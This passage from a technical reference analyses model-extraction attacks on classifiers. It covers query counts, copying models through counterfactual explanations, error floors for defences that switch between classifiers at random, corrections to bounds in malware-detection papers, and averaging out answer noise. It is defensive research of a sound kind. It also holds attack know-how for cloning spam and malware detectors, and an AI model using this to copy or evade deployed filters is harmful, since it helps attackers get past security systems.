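| Imitation error ε | Random examples, d/ε | Chosen queries, d·ln(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 147 |
| 1% | 6,400 | 295 |
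| 0.1% | 64,000 | 442 |
| 0.01% | 640,000 | 589 |

The figures leave out constants and smaller factors, so only their growth is meaningful. As the surrogate improves, a smaller share of random examples falls where the remaining candidate rules disagree, but the attacker can always choose a query there. Each tenfold cut in error therefore multiplies the number of random examples needed by ten but adds only about 147 chosen queries.

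The rate for chosen queries depends on the input distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite it for log-concave distributions, which include the bell curve.

To see why the distribution matters, suppose all ordinary inputs lie on a circle and the target rule flags those beyond a straight line, which cuts off a short arc containing a fraction ε of them. An attacker who can query only points on the circle may have to try about 1/ε arcs before finding the flagged one, which is no better than random sampling. Querying points far outside the circle would reveal the line's direction much faster, because nearly half of all directions are flagged at that distance. The attacker can use those points only if they correspond to inputs that someone could really send.

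Chosen queries also help with some nonlinear classes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm for decision trees over yes-or-no features. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree, 1/ε and log(1/δ), with the error measured on uniformly random inputs. Theorem 2.1 assumes random examples only, so it understates what an attacker who chooses queries can do.

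### When the attacker's assumptions are wrong

Suppose the attacker searches a class F that does not contain the target t. The smallest imitation error in F,

min Pr[f(x) ≠ t(x)] over all f in F,

is the approximation error, which more queries cannot remove. It was 20% in the earlier example of threshold rules and a filter that flags scores between 40 and 60. It vanishes if the attacker considers intervals instead, which raises the VC dimension only from 1 to 2. The 20% was thus a consequence of the attacker's choice of class. An attacker who is unsure can merge several candidate classes, and for finite classes this is cheap. Searching ten classes of equal size instead of one adds ln(10)/ε queries, or 230 at ε = 1%.

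Another remedy is to store the answers. Ben-David and colleagues study a learner that repeats the recorded answer for any input it has seen and otherwise uses the rule in F that best fits the data. With a fixed target a recorded answer is always right, so if inputs recur often enough, the surrogate can do better than any rule in F. The reduction in examples depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules differ. For a fixed VC dimension and confidence, Ben-David and colleagues cut the number of examples from about K/ε to about K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 yes-or-no features, K is at most about a million and its cube root about 100. Linear rules over real-valued features have infinite diameter, and for such classes the number of examples must grow like 1/ε².

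In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) measured how choosing the wrong model class for the surrogate affects attacks on decision trees and random forests. Surrogates of the target's own type always imitated it better than a neural network did. Also knowing the target's training settings gave no further advantage. The network had only two layers of 20 units, so a larger one might have done better.

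Missing features are harder to make up for. If a spam filter uses the sender's reputation as well as the text, the same message can pass when sent from one account and be blocked when sent from another. A surrogate that uses only the text can't reproduce both results, and more queries won't help. It may still work well enough for a spammer who always sends from the same account, since the reputation then changes little.

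The theorem also assumes that the attacker samples from the distribution on which the error will be measured. Suppose invoices make up 20% of a company's mail but only 2% of the attacker's sample. A surrogate that is wrong on half the invoices and right on everything else has an error of 1% on the sample and 10% on the company's mail. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in the real mail as in the sample, the error on the real mail is at most c times the error on the sample, and the attacker can compensate with about c times as many queries. This guarantee does not cover inputs that never occur in the sample. In 2010, Nelson and colleagues left open the question of what an attacker could learn about a target from samples of a shifted distribution, and Theorem 2.1 does not settle it.

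Finally, an "efficiently learnable" class may still need too many examples to learn in practice. Vorobeychik and Li's definition requires the number of examples to be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, but does not limit how it grows with the number of features. The class of all possible rules over 30 yes-or-no features is finite, so it counts as efficiently learnable. At ε = 1%, the finite-class bound for it is about 74 billion examples, although only about a billion different inputs exist. Neither the attacker nor the defender could learn from that class in practice. Even when both need similar amounts of data, the defender may have millions of labelled examples while the attacker can make only a few thousand queries unnoticed.

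### Neural networks

For neural networks, the weak premise is that an efficient learner exists. A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so a moderate number of answers is enough to determine a good copy, but computing that copy is difficult. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every small network on every distribution, because some small networks compute decryption functions.

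Yet developers train networks successfully every day. Hardness results of this kind concern the worst network and the worst distribution, whereas a training algorithm found the deployed network, usually from natural data. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a similar gap in their own field. Many of its problems are NP-hard, but solvers for one major type have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, and problems once out of reach now take seconds or minutes.

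Worst-case hardness therefore doesn't make a particular network hard to copy, but it limits the theorem. The third step of the proof needs an algorithm that works for every distribution of labelled inputs. A company that has trained an accurate image classifier has shown only that its algorithm works on one set of images with their true labels. The attacker has to fit the trained network's labels instead, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same algorithm will fit them to whatever precision the attacker wants.

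Experiments have to fill this gap, and they support a weaker claim. The trained copies described earlier often agreed with their targets on more than 90% of ordinary test images, but not on all of them. Vorobeychik and Li mention one possible reason: a learning algorithm may settle on a rule that is better than similar rules but not the best overall. Such a shortfall comes from limits in the attacker's training method, so a defender can't rely on it as a minimum error. For example, computing a small network's weights directly instead of training a copy avoided it.

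### Answers that come with explanations

Some services explain their decisions by giving a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the answer. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were 2,000 euros higher. Each counterfactual reveals a point on the decision boundary, which an attacker who sees only hard labels would have to search for. Two recent papers bound the number of counterfactual queries needed to copy a target exactly.

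*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers. For example, a target might answer "yes" when 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3. If the attacker queries (3, 0) and the service measures change by straight-line distance, the counterfactual is (1.8, 0.6). The shortest route to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, so the step from the query to the counterfactual, (−1.2, 0.6), is proportional to the weights (2, −1). Putting the counterfactual into 2x₁ − x₂ then gives the cut-off, 3. For any number of features, the attacker needs only one counterfactual and a label to show which side of the boundary means "yes". By comparison, the hard-label attack described earlier took 900 queries to approximate a rule with 64 features.

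The service could instead measure change by the largest adjustment to any single feature. The counterfactual for (3, 0) is then (2, 1), and the attacker learns only the signs of the weights from the step (−1, 1). The attacker has to collect several boundary points and solve for the line through them. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals are normally enough for this distance and for the sum of all adjustments, with 2p − 1 in the worst case. These are upper bounds, and their example with two features takes two queries instead of three, although Vidal and Ferry write that p + 1 queries "are required". Such a distance may slow an attacker down, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

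A service can also return robust counterfactuals, which lie a safety margin beyond the boundary so that small deviations don't reverse the answer. For the two distances that need several boundary points, using robust counterfactuals doubles the total to p + 1 counterfactuals and p + 1 labels, provided the attacker knows the margin. All these results assume that features can take any real value, that the service returns exactly the closest counterfactual, and that the attacker knows how it measures distance. Rounding the features or returning a counterfactual that is close but not the closest would break the one-query attack.

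Khouna and colleagues' bounds concern decision trees and forests, which divide the input space into boxes by comparing one feature at a time with a fixed value. Their attacker asks for the counterfactual closest to the centre of a region, splits the region at each feature value that the counterfactual reveals, and repeats this in every part. A region with no counterfactual has the same answer throughout. If feature j has s_j different split values, the worst-case number of queries is

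2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1.

Two features with three splits each take at most 31 queries, but ten such features can take over two million. An all-knowing attacker could confirm the most favourable tree with those 30 splits in 61 queries. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that keeps dividing regions in this way can guarantee a better ratio of its queries to the all-knowing attacker's. They also give a simpler bound, of the order of s₁s₂…s_m, but it omits a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of features. An exact copy is guaranteed only if the service finds the closest counterfactual within any region the attacker names, which is more than an ordinary explanation offers.

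In their experiments, the attack copied a forest of 100 trees and nearly 6,900 nodes exactly with about 130 queries. The forest was trained on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records with only five features, so its many trees reduced to relatively few boxes. The attack's advantage over Tramèr and colleagues' method of identifying leaves was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with more than 40 features. Attackers who simply trained a surrogate on counterfactuals usually did better with approximate ones than with the closest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

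## How much imitation error does random switching between classifiers force?

Random switching breaks the proof of Theorem 2.1 at its second step. The target now draws a classifier from a pool for each query, so there may be no single rule that fits all its answers, and the attacker's minimum imitation error may be above zero. Vorobeychik and Li derive an upper bound on this minimum, but two later papers on malware detection present the same expression as a lower bound. The expression equals the minimum for a pool of two classifiers, but for larger pools the minimum can be little more than half that value.

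### The cost of copying one member

The defender has a pool of n classifiers, h₁, …, hₙ, and answers each query using h_i with probability p_i, whatever the input. These probabilities add up to 1. Δ_ij is the probability that h_i and h_j label a random input differently. Imitation error is the probability that the surrogate's answer differs from a fresh random answer from the target.

Suppose the surrogate is an exact copy of h_i. With probability p_j the defender answers with h_j, and the copy then gives a different answer with probability Δ_ij. Adding this up over the pool gives an imitation error of

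Σ_j p_j Δ_ij.

The term for j = i is zero because a classifier never disagrees with itself. For example, in the following pool of three spam filters, copying the first gives an imitation error of 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 8%.

| Filter | Probability of use | Disagreement with first | With second | With third | Cost of copying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | – | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Second | 0.3 | 20% | – | 20% | 14% |
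| Third | 0.2 | 10% | 20% | – | 11% |

Theorem 2.2 assumes that each h_i is the best rule in its own efficiently learnable class H_i, and that the attacker searches all these classes together. The attacker can then efficiently find a surrogate whose imitation error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

min_i Σ_j p_j Δ_ij + ε,

which is 8% + ε in the example. One way to do this is to run the learning algorithm for each class on the target's answers and keep whichever surrogate best matches some answers held back for testing. The best rule in H_i fits the answers at least as well as h_i does, so the winning surrogate can't be much worse than the cheapest copy. The algorithms have to cope with answers that no rule fits perfectly. As noted earlier, this can multiply the number of random examples needed by about 1/ε, so switching can slow the attacker down as well as limit the final result.

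Corollary 2.3 bounds the disagreements by error rates. Two classifiers can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so Δ_ij is at most ε_i + ε_j, the sum of their errors on the defender's own task. Copying any one member therefore gives an imitation error of at most twice the largest member error. If every filter in a pool misclassifies at most 2% of mail, the attacker can get the imitation error down to about 4%, regardless of the number of filters or how the defender mixes them. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that reverse engineering remains easy when all the members are accurate.

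Neither result rules out a better surrogate. Vorobeychik and Li call the expression in Theorem 2.2 a bound and ask when it is tight. However, the printed theorem sets it equal to the symbol they defined as the error of the attacker's best fit, which may have encouraged the later misreading.

### The exact floor for two classifiers

With only two classifiers, the bound is exact. Let p be the probability that the defender uses h₁, and Δ the disagreement between h₁ and h₂. Proposition 2.4 gives the smallest imitation error as

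Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

The proof splits the inputs by whether the two classifiers agree. Where they agree, the target's answer is certain, so a surrogate can always match it. Where they disagree, the target gives h₁'s answer with probability p and h₂'s with probability 1 − p. A surrogate that gives h₁'s answer is then wrong with probability 1 − p, one that gives h₂'s is wrong with probability p, and one that chooses between them at random has an error between these two values. No surrogate can therefore have an error below min(p, 1 − p) on these inputs, which make up a share Δ of the total. A copy of the more frequently used classifier achieves this minimum.

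The lower bound holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, hypothesis class or query budget. It is highest, at Δ/2, when the defender uses each classifier half the time. With this even split, every surrogate is wrong half the time on inputs where the classifiers disagree. This helps the attacker, who only needs to learn the answers the classifiers share.

Now suppose that h₁ is wrong on 20% of inputs, h₂ is wrong on 10%, and p = 1/2. These error rates alone do not determine the floor, which also depends on how often both classifiers are wrong about the same input. If b is the probability of a shared mistake, then

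Δ = 0.2 + 0.1 − 2b.

Shared mistakes can't be more common than the better classifier's mistakes, so b lies between 0 and 0.1.

| How the mistakes overlap | Both wrong (b) | Disagreement (Δ) | Floor (Δ/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ makes all of h₂'s mistakes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mistakes are independent | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| The classifiers are never wrong together | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The floor is therefore between 0.05 and 0.15.

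### An upper bound read as a lower bound

Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, in *RHMD* (2017), give a very different range for the same case. Their paper proposes hardware malware detectors that switch at random. Such detectors judge a program by low-level measurements that the processor can collect while it runs, such as the mix of instructions it executes. To support the design, they state a theorem that they describe as a combination of Theorem 2.2 and Corollary 2.3. In the notation used here, it reads

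min_i Σ_j p_j Δ_ij ≤ smallest error the attacker can reach ≤ 2 max_i ε_i.

(The paper prints p_i where the first sum should have p_j, but this makes no difference when all members are equally likely.) From this, the paper concludes that the attacker's smallest error lies between 0.15 and 0.4 for two classifiers with errors of 0.2 and 0.1, chosen with equal probability.

The 0.4 is twice the larger error, as in Corollary 2.3. The 0.15 is half of 0.3, which assumes that the two classifiers never make the same mistake. Both numbers are upper bounds on the floor, and 0.4 is the looser one. The correct range is 0.05 to 0.15, while the published range is 0.15 to 0.4, so a defender who relied on the published range would mistake the best possible outcome, 0.15, for the worst.

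Part of the claim still holds. If the classifiers disagree on some inputs and the defender uses all of them, the minimum imitation error is above zero, whereas it is zero for a fixed rule that the attacker can learn. Khasawneh and colleagues also measured an attacker error of about 25% for a pool of six detectors, but that is the error of particular trained surrogates and may be higher than the minimum.

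*Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) repeats the same inequality. It proposes running a single malware detector at such a low voltage that some of its multiplications go wrong at random. Each pattern of faults acts as a different classifier, so the pool has many more than two. The first half of the inequality can fail for such a pool, and Vorobeychik and Li warn right after Proposition 2.4 that the result does not hold for more than two classifiers.

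### Why a copy of one member may not be the best surrogate

Suppose a pool has three equally likely classifiers, and each departs from the majority on a different 10% of inputs. All three agree on the remaining 70%. Any two disagree on 20% of inputs, so an attacker who copies one of them has an average error of 2/3 × 20% = 13.3%. Copying the majority instead lowers the error to 10%.

| Inputs | Who departs from the majority | Error of a copy of h₁ | Error of a copy of the majority |
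|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | h₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10% | h₂ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10% | h₃ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All inputs | | 13.3% | 10% |

The copy of h₁ does worse than the majority rule on inputs where h₁ alone disagrees with the other classifiers, because the defender's answer there differs from h₁'s two times out of three. The majority rule always gives the likelier answer, and its error is 10%, below the 13.3% minimum implied by the malware papers' inequality.

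The majority rule may lie outside the classes that the defender's classifiers came from. For example, a majority vote of three linear rules is usually not linear. Khasawneh and colleagues argue that an attacker who looks beyond the defender's classes needs exponentially more samples. But as described earlier, taking majority votes of k rules from a class raises the VC dimension by a factor of at most the order of k log k, which is about 11 for six members, ignoring constants. Finding the best-fitting vote may still take a lot of computation, and an attacker restricted to the original classes may find nothing better than a copy of one member.

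### The floor for any pool

The correct lower bound on imitation error follows from the vote share v(x), the probability that the target classifies input x as positive. The derivations in the rest of this part are this reference's own and do not come from either malware paper or the 2014 paper.

On input x, a surrogate that answers "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − v(x), and one that answers "negative" is wrong with probability v(x). The smaller of the two is the best any surrogate can do on that input, so the floor is

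F = average over x of min(v(x), 1 − v(x)).

The weighted majority rule reaches this lower bound. In the example above, the smaller share is 1/3 on 30% of inputs and zero elsewhere, so the bound is 1/3 × 30% = 10%.

The proof uses a standard idea from learning theory. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes a "Gibbs classifier", which draws one voter at random for each input, as a switching target does. The paper compares the Gibbs classifier's answers with the true labels, but an attacker compares the surrogate's answers with those of the Gibbs classifier.

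The floor also has a simpler form. If D_j is the probability that member h_j departs from the majority rule m, then

F = Σ_j p_j D_j,

so the floor is the average rate at which members depart from the majority. Adding members therefore does not raise it unless the new members depart more often than the old ones. Suppose every member of a pool is equally likely and departs from the majority on its own separate 10% of inputs.

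| Members | Cheapest copy of a member | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3% | 10% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 18.0% | 10% |

The attacker's best result does not change as the pool grows, even though the expression in Theorem 2.2 makes a larger pool seem harder to imitate.

The expression still has some value, because the floor can't be less than half of it. Write M for the cost of the cheapest copy. Then

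M/2 ≤ F ≤ M.

The upper limit holds because a copy of a member is one of the surrogates available to the attacker. The lower limit takes three steps:

1. If h_i and h_j disagree on an input, at least one of them departs from the majority rule there. This is the triangle inequality, Δ_ij ≤ D_i + D_j.
2. Draw i and j independently with the pool's probabilities and average both sides. The right-hand side becomes 2 Σ_j p_j D_j, which is 2F.
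3. The left-hand side becomes the average cost of copying a member, which can't be lower than the cost of the cheapest copy. So M ≤ 2F.

The average in the second step is also the imitation error of a perfect replica of the whole scheme, so a perfect replica can have up to twice the imitation error of the majority rule.

For n equally likely members, the cases in which i and j are the same contribute nothing to the left-hand side. Leaving them out on both sides tightens the lower limit to

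F ≥ M · n / (2(n − 1)).

The factor is 1 for two members, which agrees with Proposition 2.4. It is 0.75 for three members and 0.6 for six. These two values equal the ratios in the table above, so the limit can't be improved without further assumptions.

Copying the single member that gives the lowest imitation error is also the best possible strategy if the defender uses one member at least half the time. The others combined can't outvote that member, so it always gives the majority answer. In the first pool of three filters, the most-used member had a probability of 0.5, so the 8% error from copying it is the lowest possible. With two classifiers, one always has a probability of at least 0.5, which is another way to see why Proposition 2.4 holds.

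These formulas assume two possible answers, so the floor can't exceed 50%. With more classes, the best surrogate gives the target's most likely answer to each input, and the floor is the average probability that the target gives a different one. *How many classifiers do we need?* (Kim, Theisen and colleagues, 2024) defines this kind of weighted majority vote for any number of classes. If three equally likely image classifiers call the same picture a cat, a dog and a fox, any surrogate will disagree with the target on it at least two times out of three.

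A defender can estimate the floor on imitation error before deploying the pool. The floor depends on the classifiers' predictions and not on the true labels, so the defender only needs to run every classifier on a sample of ordinary, unlabelled inputs and average the smaller vote share across those inputs. The floor changes with the input distribution, so an estimate for malware detectors should use a realistic mix of programs.

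### The price in accuracy

High disagreement means that some members are often wrong, and the defender has to live with their mistakes. Vorobeychik and Li observe that a defender can use less accurate classifiers to make imitation harder, at the cost of worse performance on the real task. A short argument shows how tight this constraint is. Imagine a surrogate that always gives the true label. It differs from the target exactly when the target is wrong, so its imitation error equals the target's own average error, Σ_i p_i ε_i. The floor can't be higher than the imitation error of any particular surrogate, and therefore

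F ≤ Σ_i p_i ε_i.

A randomly switching filter that misjudges 3% of mail thus has an error floor of at most 3%. This holds even if the attacker does not know the true labels, because the majority rule matches the filter's output at least as often as the true labels would.

The bound can be used to check published figures. *Stochastic-HMDs* reports that the attacker's smallest error is between 0.35 and 0.45 when the voltage falls to 0.7 volts. If no possible surrogate could do better than that, the detector would have to be wrong on at least 35% of inputs. Even if the figure covers only attackers who copy one member, the minimum error over all surrogates must be at least half as high, so the detector would be wrong on at least 17.5% of inputs.

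The defender also gives up the accuracy of a majority vote. In the pool of three equally likely members, suppose that the majority is always right, so every departure from it is a mistake. A deterministic ensemble that takes the majority vote would then make no errors, whereas the switching target is wrong 10% of the time. The 10% floor therefore consists entirely of errors that voting would have avoided. More generally, whenever the target is wrong, either the majority is wrong or the target has departed from it. The floor is therefore at least as large as the accuracy lost by switching instead of voting.

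But voting doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues cite a proof that a majority vote can have up to twice the average error of its members, and some contrived pools reach this limit. They also cite a proof that the vote's error is no higher than the average in "competent" pools, where, roughly, correct majorities are more common than wrong ones.

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, measured how much accuracy random switching loses in an early test on spam. They reduced each email to 20 features and trained one classifier on all of them. They also trained two classifiers on random subsets of ten features each and switched between them at random. On ordinary mail, the single classifier was 98.4% accurate and the switching pair 96.2%. The pair's 3.8% error rate is also an upper limit on the minimum imitation error that switching forces,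 so the defender gave up 2.2 percentage points of accuracy to force at most 3.8 points of imitation error. The pair did much better than the single classifier on mail altered to evade the filters, which suggests that low imitation error and successful evasion don't always occur together.

### When to mix and when to use the better classifier

Theorem 3.1 sets out when the trade is worth making with two classifiers. Let h₂ be the more accurate one, so that ε₂ ≤ ε₁, and let p be the probability of using h₁. The defender chooses a weight β between 0 and 1 for the attacker's imitation error, gives weight 1 − β to the target's own error, and maximises

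β · (imitation error) − (1 − β) · (own error).

The best choice is an even split if

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂),

and the better classifier alone if the inequality goes the other way. If the two sides are equal, any p from 0 to 1/2 is equally good.

The defender does best at either p = 0 or p = 1/2. Between these values, each increase of 0.01 in p adds 0.01Δ to the floor on imitation error and 0.01(ε₁ − ε₂) to the defender's own error. Both rates are constant, so if the first increase is worthwhile, so are all the others up to 1/2. Past 1/2 the floor falls, while the defender's own error keeps rising or, if the classifiers are equally accurate, stays the same. Vorobeychik and Li call it surprising that the best p jumps from 1/2 to 0 as the better classifier's advantage grows, because one might expect the defender to shift towards that classifier gradually.

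In the example with errors of 0.2 and 0.1, the even split raises the defender's own error from 0.10 to 0.15. If the classifiers never make the same mistake, Δ is 0.3 and the floor on imitation error rises from 0 to 0.15. Mixing is then worthwhile when 0.15β exceeds 0.05(1 − β), which requires β above 0.25. If the mistakes are independent, the threshold is about 0.28. If h₁ makes all of h₂'s mistakes and others, the floor rises by only 0.05 and β has to be above 0.5.

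The threshold is at most 0.5, because two classifiers whose error rates differ by some amount must disagree on at least that share of inputs. A defender who cares more about imitation error than about accuracy should therefore mix evenly whenever the classifiers disagree. If the two are equally accurate, mixing doesn't reduce accuracy, so any positive β justifies it.

Later work has sometimes omitted the condition. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) states that choosing classifiers uniformly at random gives the best protection against an active adversary, and that Vorobeychik and Li proved this formally. Vorobeychik and Li's 2014 paper does reach that conclusion for its model of targeted attacks, but the result in Theorem 3.1 depends on β, Δ and the gap in accuracy. Against indiscriminate attacks, the defender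 often does best not to randomize.

The objective also counts imitation error as harmful to the attacker in itself. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that it does not model how such errors affect a real attack. Without such a model, a defender has no obvious way to choose β, because the harm from a missed malicious file depends on what the attacker does with the surrogate.

### Accurate members disagree less

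The theory predicts that switching between good classifiers forces little imitation error, and Vorobeychik and Li's spam experiments are consistent with this. They divided the features of the Enron emails into two non-overlapping sets, trained a classifier on each, and switched evenly between the two. They did this once with naive Bayes and once with support vector machines. Switching made the target considerably harder to imitate when the defender had trained on few emails, but this advantage faded as the training sample grew.

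They attribute this to Δ. Classifiers trained on few emails make more mistakes and differ more from each other, while with plenty of data both get closer to the correct rule and therefore to each other. Corollary 2.3 implies the same thing, since two members that both make fewer errors have less room to disagree. The evidence covers only pairs of classifiers of the same type on one collection of emails. The fading is more telling because the two members used entirely different features, which should have helped keep their predictions different.

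Neural networks trained separately on the same task also tend to disagree less than they could. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) discusses pairs of networks with the same design, trained on separately drawn datasets of equal size. If both have an error of ε, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2ε of inputs. Earlier experiments had found that the disagreement was nearly equal to ε, for neural networks as well as for kernel support vector machines and decision trees. Switching between two such classifiers with equal probability would therefore force an imitation error of at least about ε/2. If each classifier has 10% error, this floor is about 5%. The theoretical maximum is 10%, and independent mistakes on a two-class task would give 9%.

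Accuracy also limits how much a defender can gain by using members of different designs or from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that two models with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes agree on at least 81% of inputs, because both are right that often. Real models' mistakes are often far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on questions both models in a pair missed, pairs that shared a developer, a base architecture or a similar size gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate pairs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although they had no publicly stated connection. A defender therefore can't infer a high Δ from the members having different developers, and has to measure it.

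Some training methods push disagreement towards zero. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves this for models that predict numbers, with disagreement defined as the average squared difference between two models trained on independent samples. Disagreement falls to zero as gradient boosting adds more small corrections to a model, or as stacking combines more models into one. The proofs don't cover hard labels, where a tiny difference in score can flip an answer near the boundary, but they show that separate data and training runs don't guarantee a diverse pool.

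All these figures are for ordinary inputs, and members can disagree much more on unusual ones. In the clothing-image experiment described earlier, the agreement rates were 93.4% on ordinary images and 67.1% on altered ones. At those rates, an evenly mixed pair would have a minimum imitation error of 3.3% on ordinary images and about 16.5% on altered ones.

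## Can the attacker average the randomness away?

An attacker can still learn the vote share, or the weighted majority rule, as precisely as the query budget allows, because the error floor limits only how well a surrogate can match the target's fresh random answers. In the earlier example, the defender uses two spam filters 70% and 30% of the time, and they disagree on 20% of mail, so every surrogate differs from a fresh answer at least 6% of the time. But an attacker who sends one disputed message 1,000 times will get about 700 answers one way and 300 the other, which reveals the majority rule's label for that message and how often the target departs from it.

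### Learning the vote share

In *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, Kearns and Schapire studied targets that classify the same input sometimes as positive and sometimes as negative, which they called probabilistic concepts. One of their examples is weather prediction, where identical measurements can come before rain or sunshine. A randomly switching classifier is also a probabilistic concept, and the function to learn is its vote share v(x).

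According to *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026), Kearns and Schapire separated learning a decision rule from learning the underlying probabilities, and used squared error to study the probabilities. To see why squared error works, write a positive answer as 1 and a negative one as 0, and let s(x) be the probability that the surrogate predicts. The expected squared error on input x is

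(s(x) − v(x))² + v(x)(1 − v(x)).

The second term comes from the target's randomness, and no surrogate can reduce it. The first is zero only when the surrogate predicts the vote share v(x) exactly. Minimising squared error on the recorded answers therefore moves the surrogate's predictions towards v(x), even though the attacker never observes v(x) and does not have to send any input twice. In the example, the average error stops falling at 0.21 × 20% = 0.042. A perfect estimate of the vote share would have the same error, so this plateau does not show that the surrogate has failed to learn.

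An attacker who cares about one particular input can simply repeat it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of positive answers among n independent ones is off by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Estimating a vote share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence therefore takes

n ≥ ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²) ≈ 184.4,

or 185 repeats. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. Finding only the majority's answer is often much cheaper. On a message that splits the pool 70/30, the majority of 17 answers is right about 96% of the time.

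Vote shares can also reveal the individual classifiers. When an input crosses the boundary of member h_i and no other, the vote share jumps by p_i, the probability that the defender uses h_i. An attacker who maps these jumps traces each member's boundary. With n equally likely members, every vote share is a multiple of 1/n, so an estimate within 1/(2n) identifies the exact share. For six members this takes about 266 repeats per input, and mapping whole boundaries takes many inputs.

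An attacker who wants only the majority rule can train on single answers and treat departures from the majority as noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a bound for this kind of learning. If the best surrogate has error F, getting within ε of that error takes on the order of d(F + ε)/ε² random examples, where d is the VC dimension of the attacker's class. With F = 6% and ε = 1%, that is about seven times as many as for a fixed target. A surrogate within 1 percentage point of the 6% floor differs from the majority rule on at most 2.5% of inputs, because each departure from the majority raises the chance of a mismatch by at least 40 percentage points, the increase from 30% to 70% on a disputed message.

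### How much do random errors slow the attacker down?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues answer this question in Proposition 1 for an attacker who chooses the queries. They treat the target as a fixed rule with random errors added, where ρ is the highest probability, over all inputs, that an answer differs from the fixed rule. For a randomly switching target, the fixed rule is the weighted majority rule, and ρ is the largest minority share on any input, which is 0.3 in the example.

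Suppose an active learner needs q error-free answers to reach its target precision with probability at least 1 − δ. If ρ is below one half, an attacker can reach the same precision with probability at least 1 − 2δ, using

q · 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ)

queries. The attacker runs the same learner but sends each query r times and gives the learner the most common answer. That answer is wrong with probability at most e^(−r(1−2ρ)²/8). The chance that any of the q majority answers is wrong is at most q times this, which falls to δ when r = 8/(1 − 2ρ)² · ln(q/δ). The learner's own chance of failure adds another δ.

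As described earlier, copying a digit classifier with 64 features took 900 error-free queries. The table applies the formula to this case with δ = 0.01. The last column, derived from information theory, gives the number of noisy answers that together carry as much information as one reliable yes-or-no answer.

| Highest chance of a wrong answer (ρ) | Repeats per query | Total queries | Noisy answers worth one reliable one |
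|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 143 | 128,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 570 | 513,000 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 2,282 | 2.05 million | 34 |
| 0.45 | 9,126 | 8.2 million | 138 |

At Amazon's price, the 2.05 million queries for ρ = 0.4 would cost $205. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that flipping answers at a constant rate cannot protect a two-class model, because the attack works at any rate below one half and a service that flips half or more of its answers is useless to its customers. With more classes, the attack can work at even higher error rates. If a service gives the right class 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over nine wrong classes, the right class is still the most common answer.

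In practice the attack needed far fewer queries than the formula suggests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried a noise-tolerant method from Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*. With ρ = 0.4, it copied the digit classifier to the same precision with 36,546 queries, for $3.65. That is about 40 times the error-free count but 1/56 of the formula's figure.

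Part of the gap comes from a loose constant in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality would allow 2 instead of 8, which cuts the total to about 513,000. The remaining factor of 14 comes from repeating each of the 900 queries until its answer is nearly certain before choosing the next one. A noise-tolerant learner can instead treat each answer as weak evidence, adjust the odds of the candidate rules slightly and move on to a more informative query. By the last column of the table, 900 reliable answers are equivalent to about 31,000 noisy ones, which is close to the 36,546 that the experiment used. The comparison is rough because the 900 queries came from a different algorithm, and their answers may not each have carried a full bit of information.

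The experiment used a constant error rate, which the attacker knew in advance. Random switching makes the rate vary, since the rate is zero wherever the members agree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that Chen and colleagues' approach also covers varying rates, as long as every rate stays below some ρ less than one half.

### A new classifier for every query

A defender can escape Proposition 1 by making the error rate approach one half on the inputs that attackers most want to query. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) proposes a defence that does this. The defender learns a bell-shaped distribution of linear classifiers, with a mean weight vector μ and a spread chosen so that any classifier drawn from it is accurate. Standard software can find this distribution efficiently. For every query, the defender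 draws a new weight vector w and answers with the sign of w·x.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues summarise the defence's original tests. Simulated attackers used active learning against this defence, a fixed classifier, and a fixed classifier with random noise added to its score. Across 15 datasets, the surrogate's geometric error was typically about ten times larger when the defender drew a new classifier for each query. The defence caused no notable loss of accuracy.

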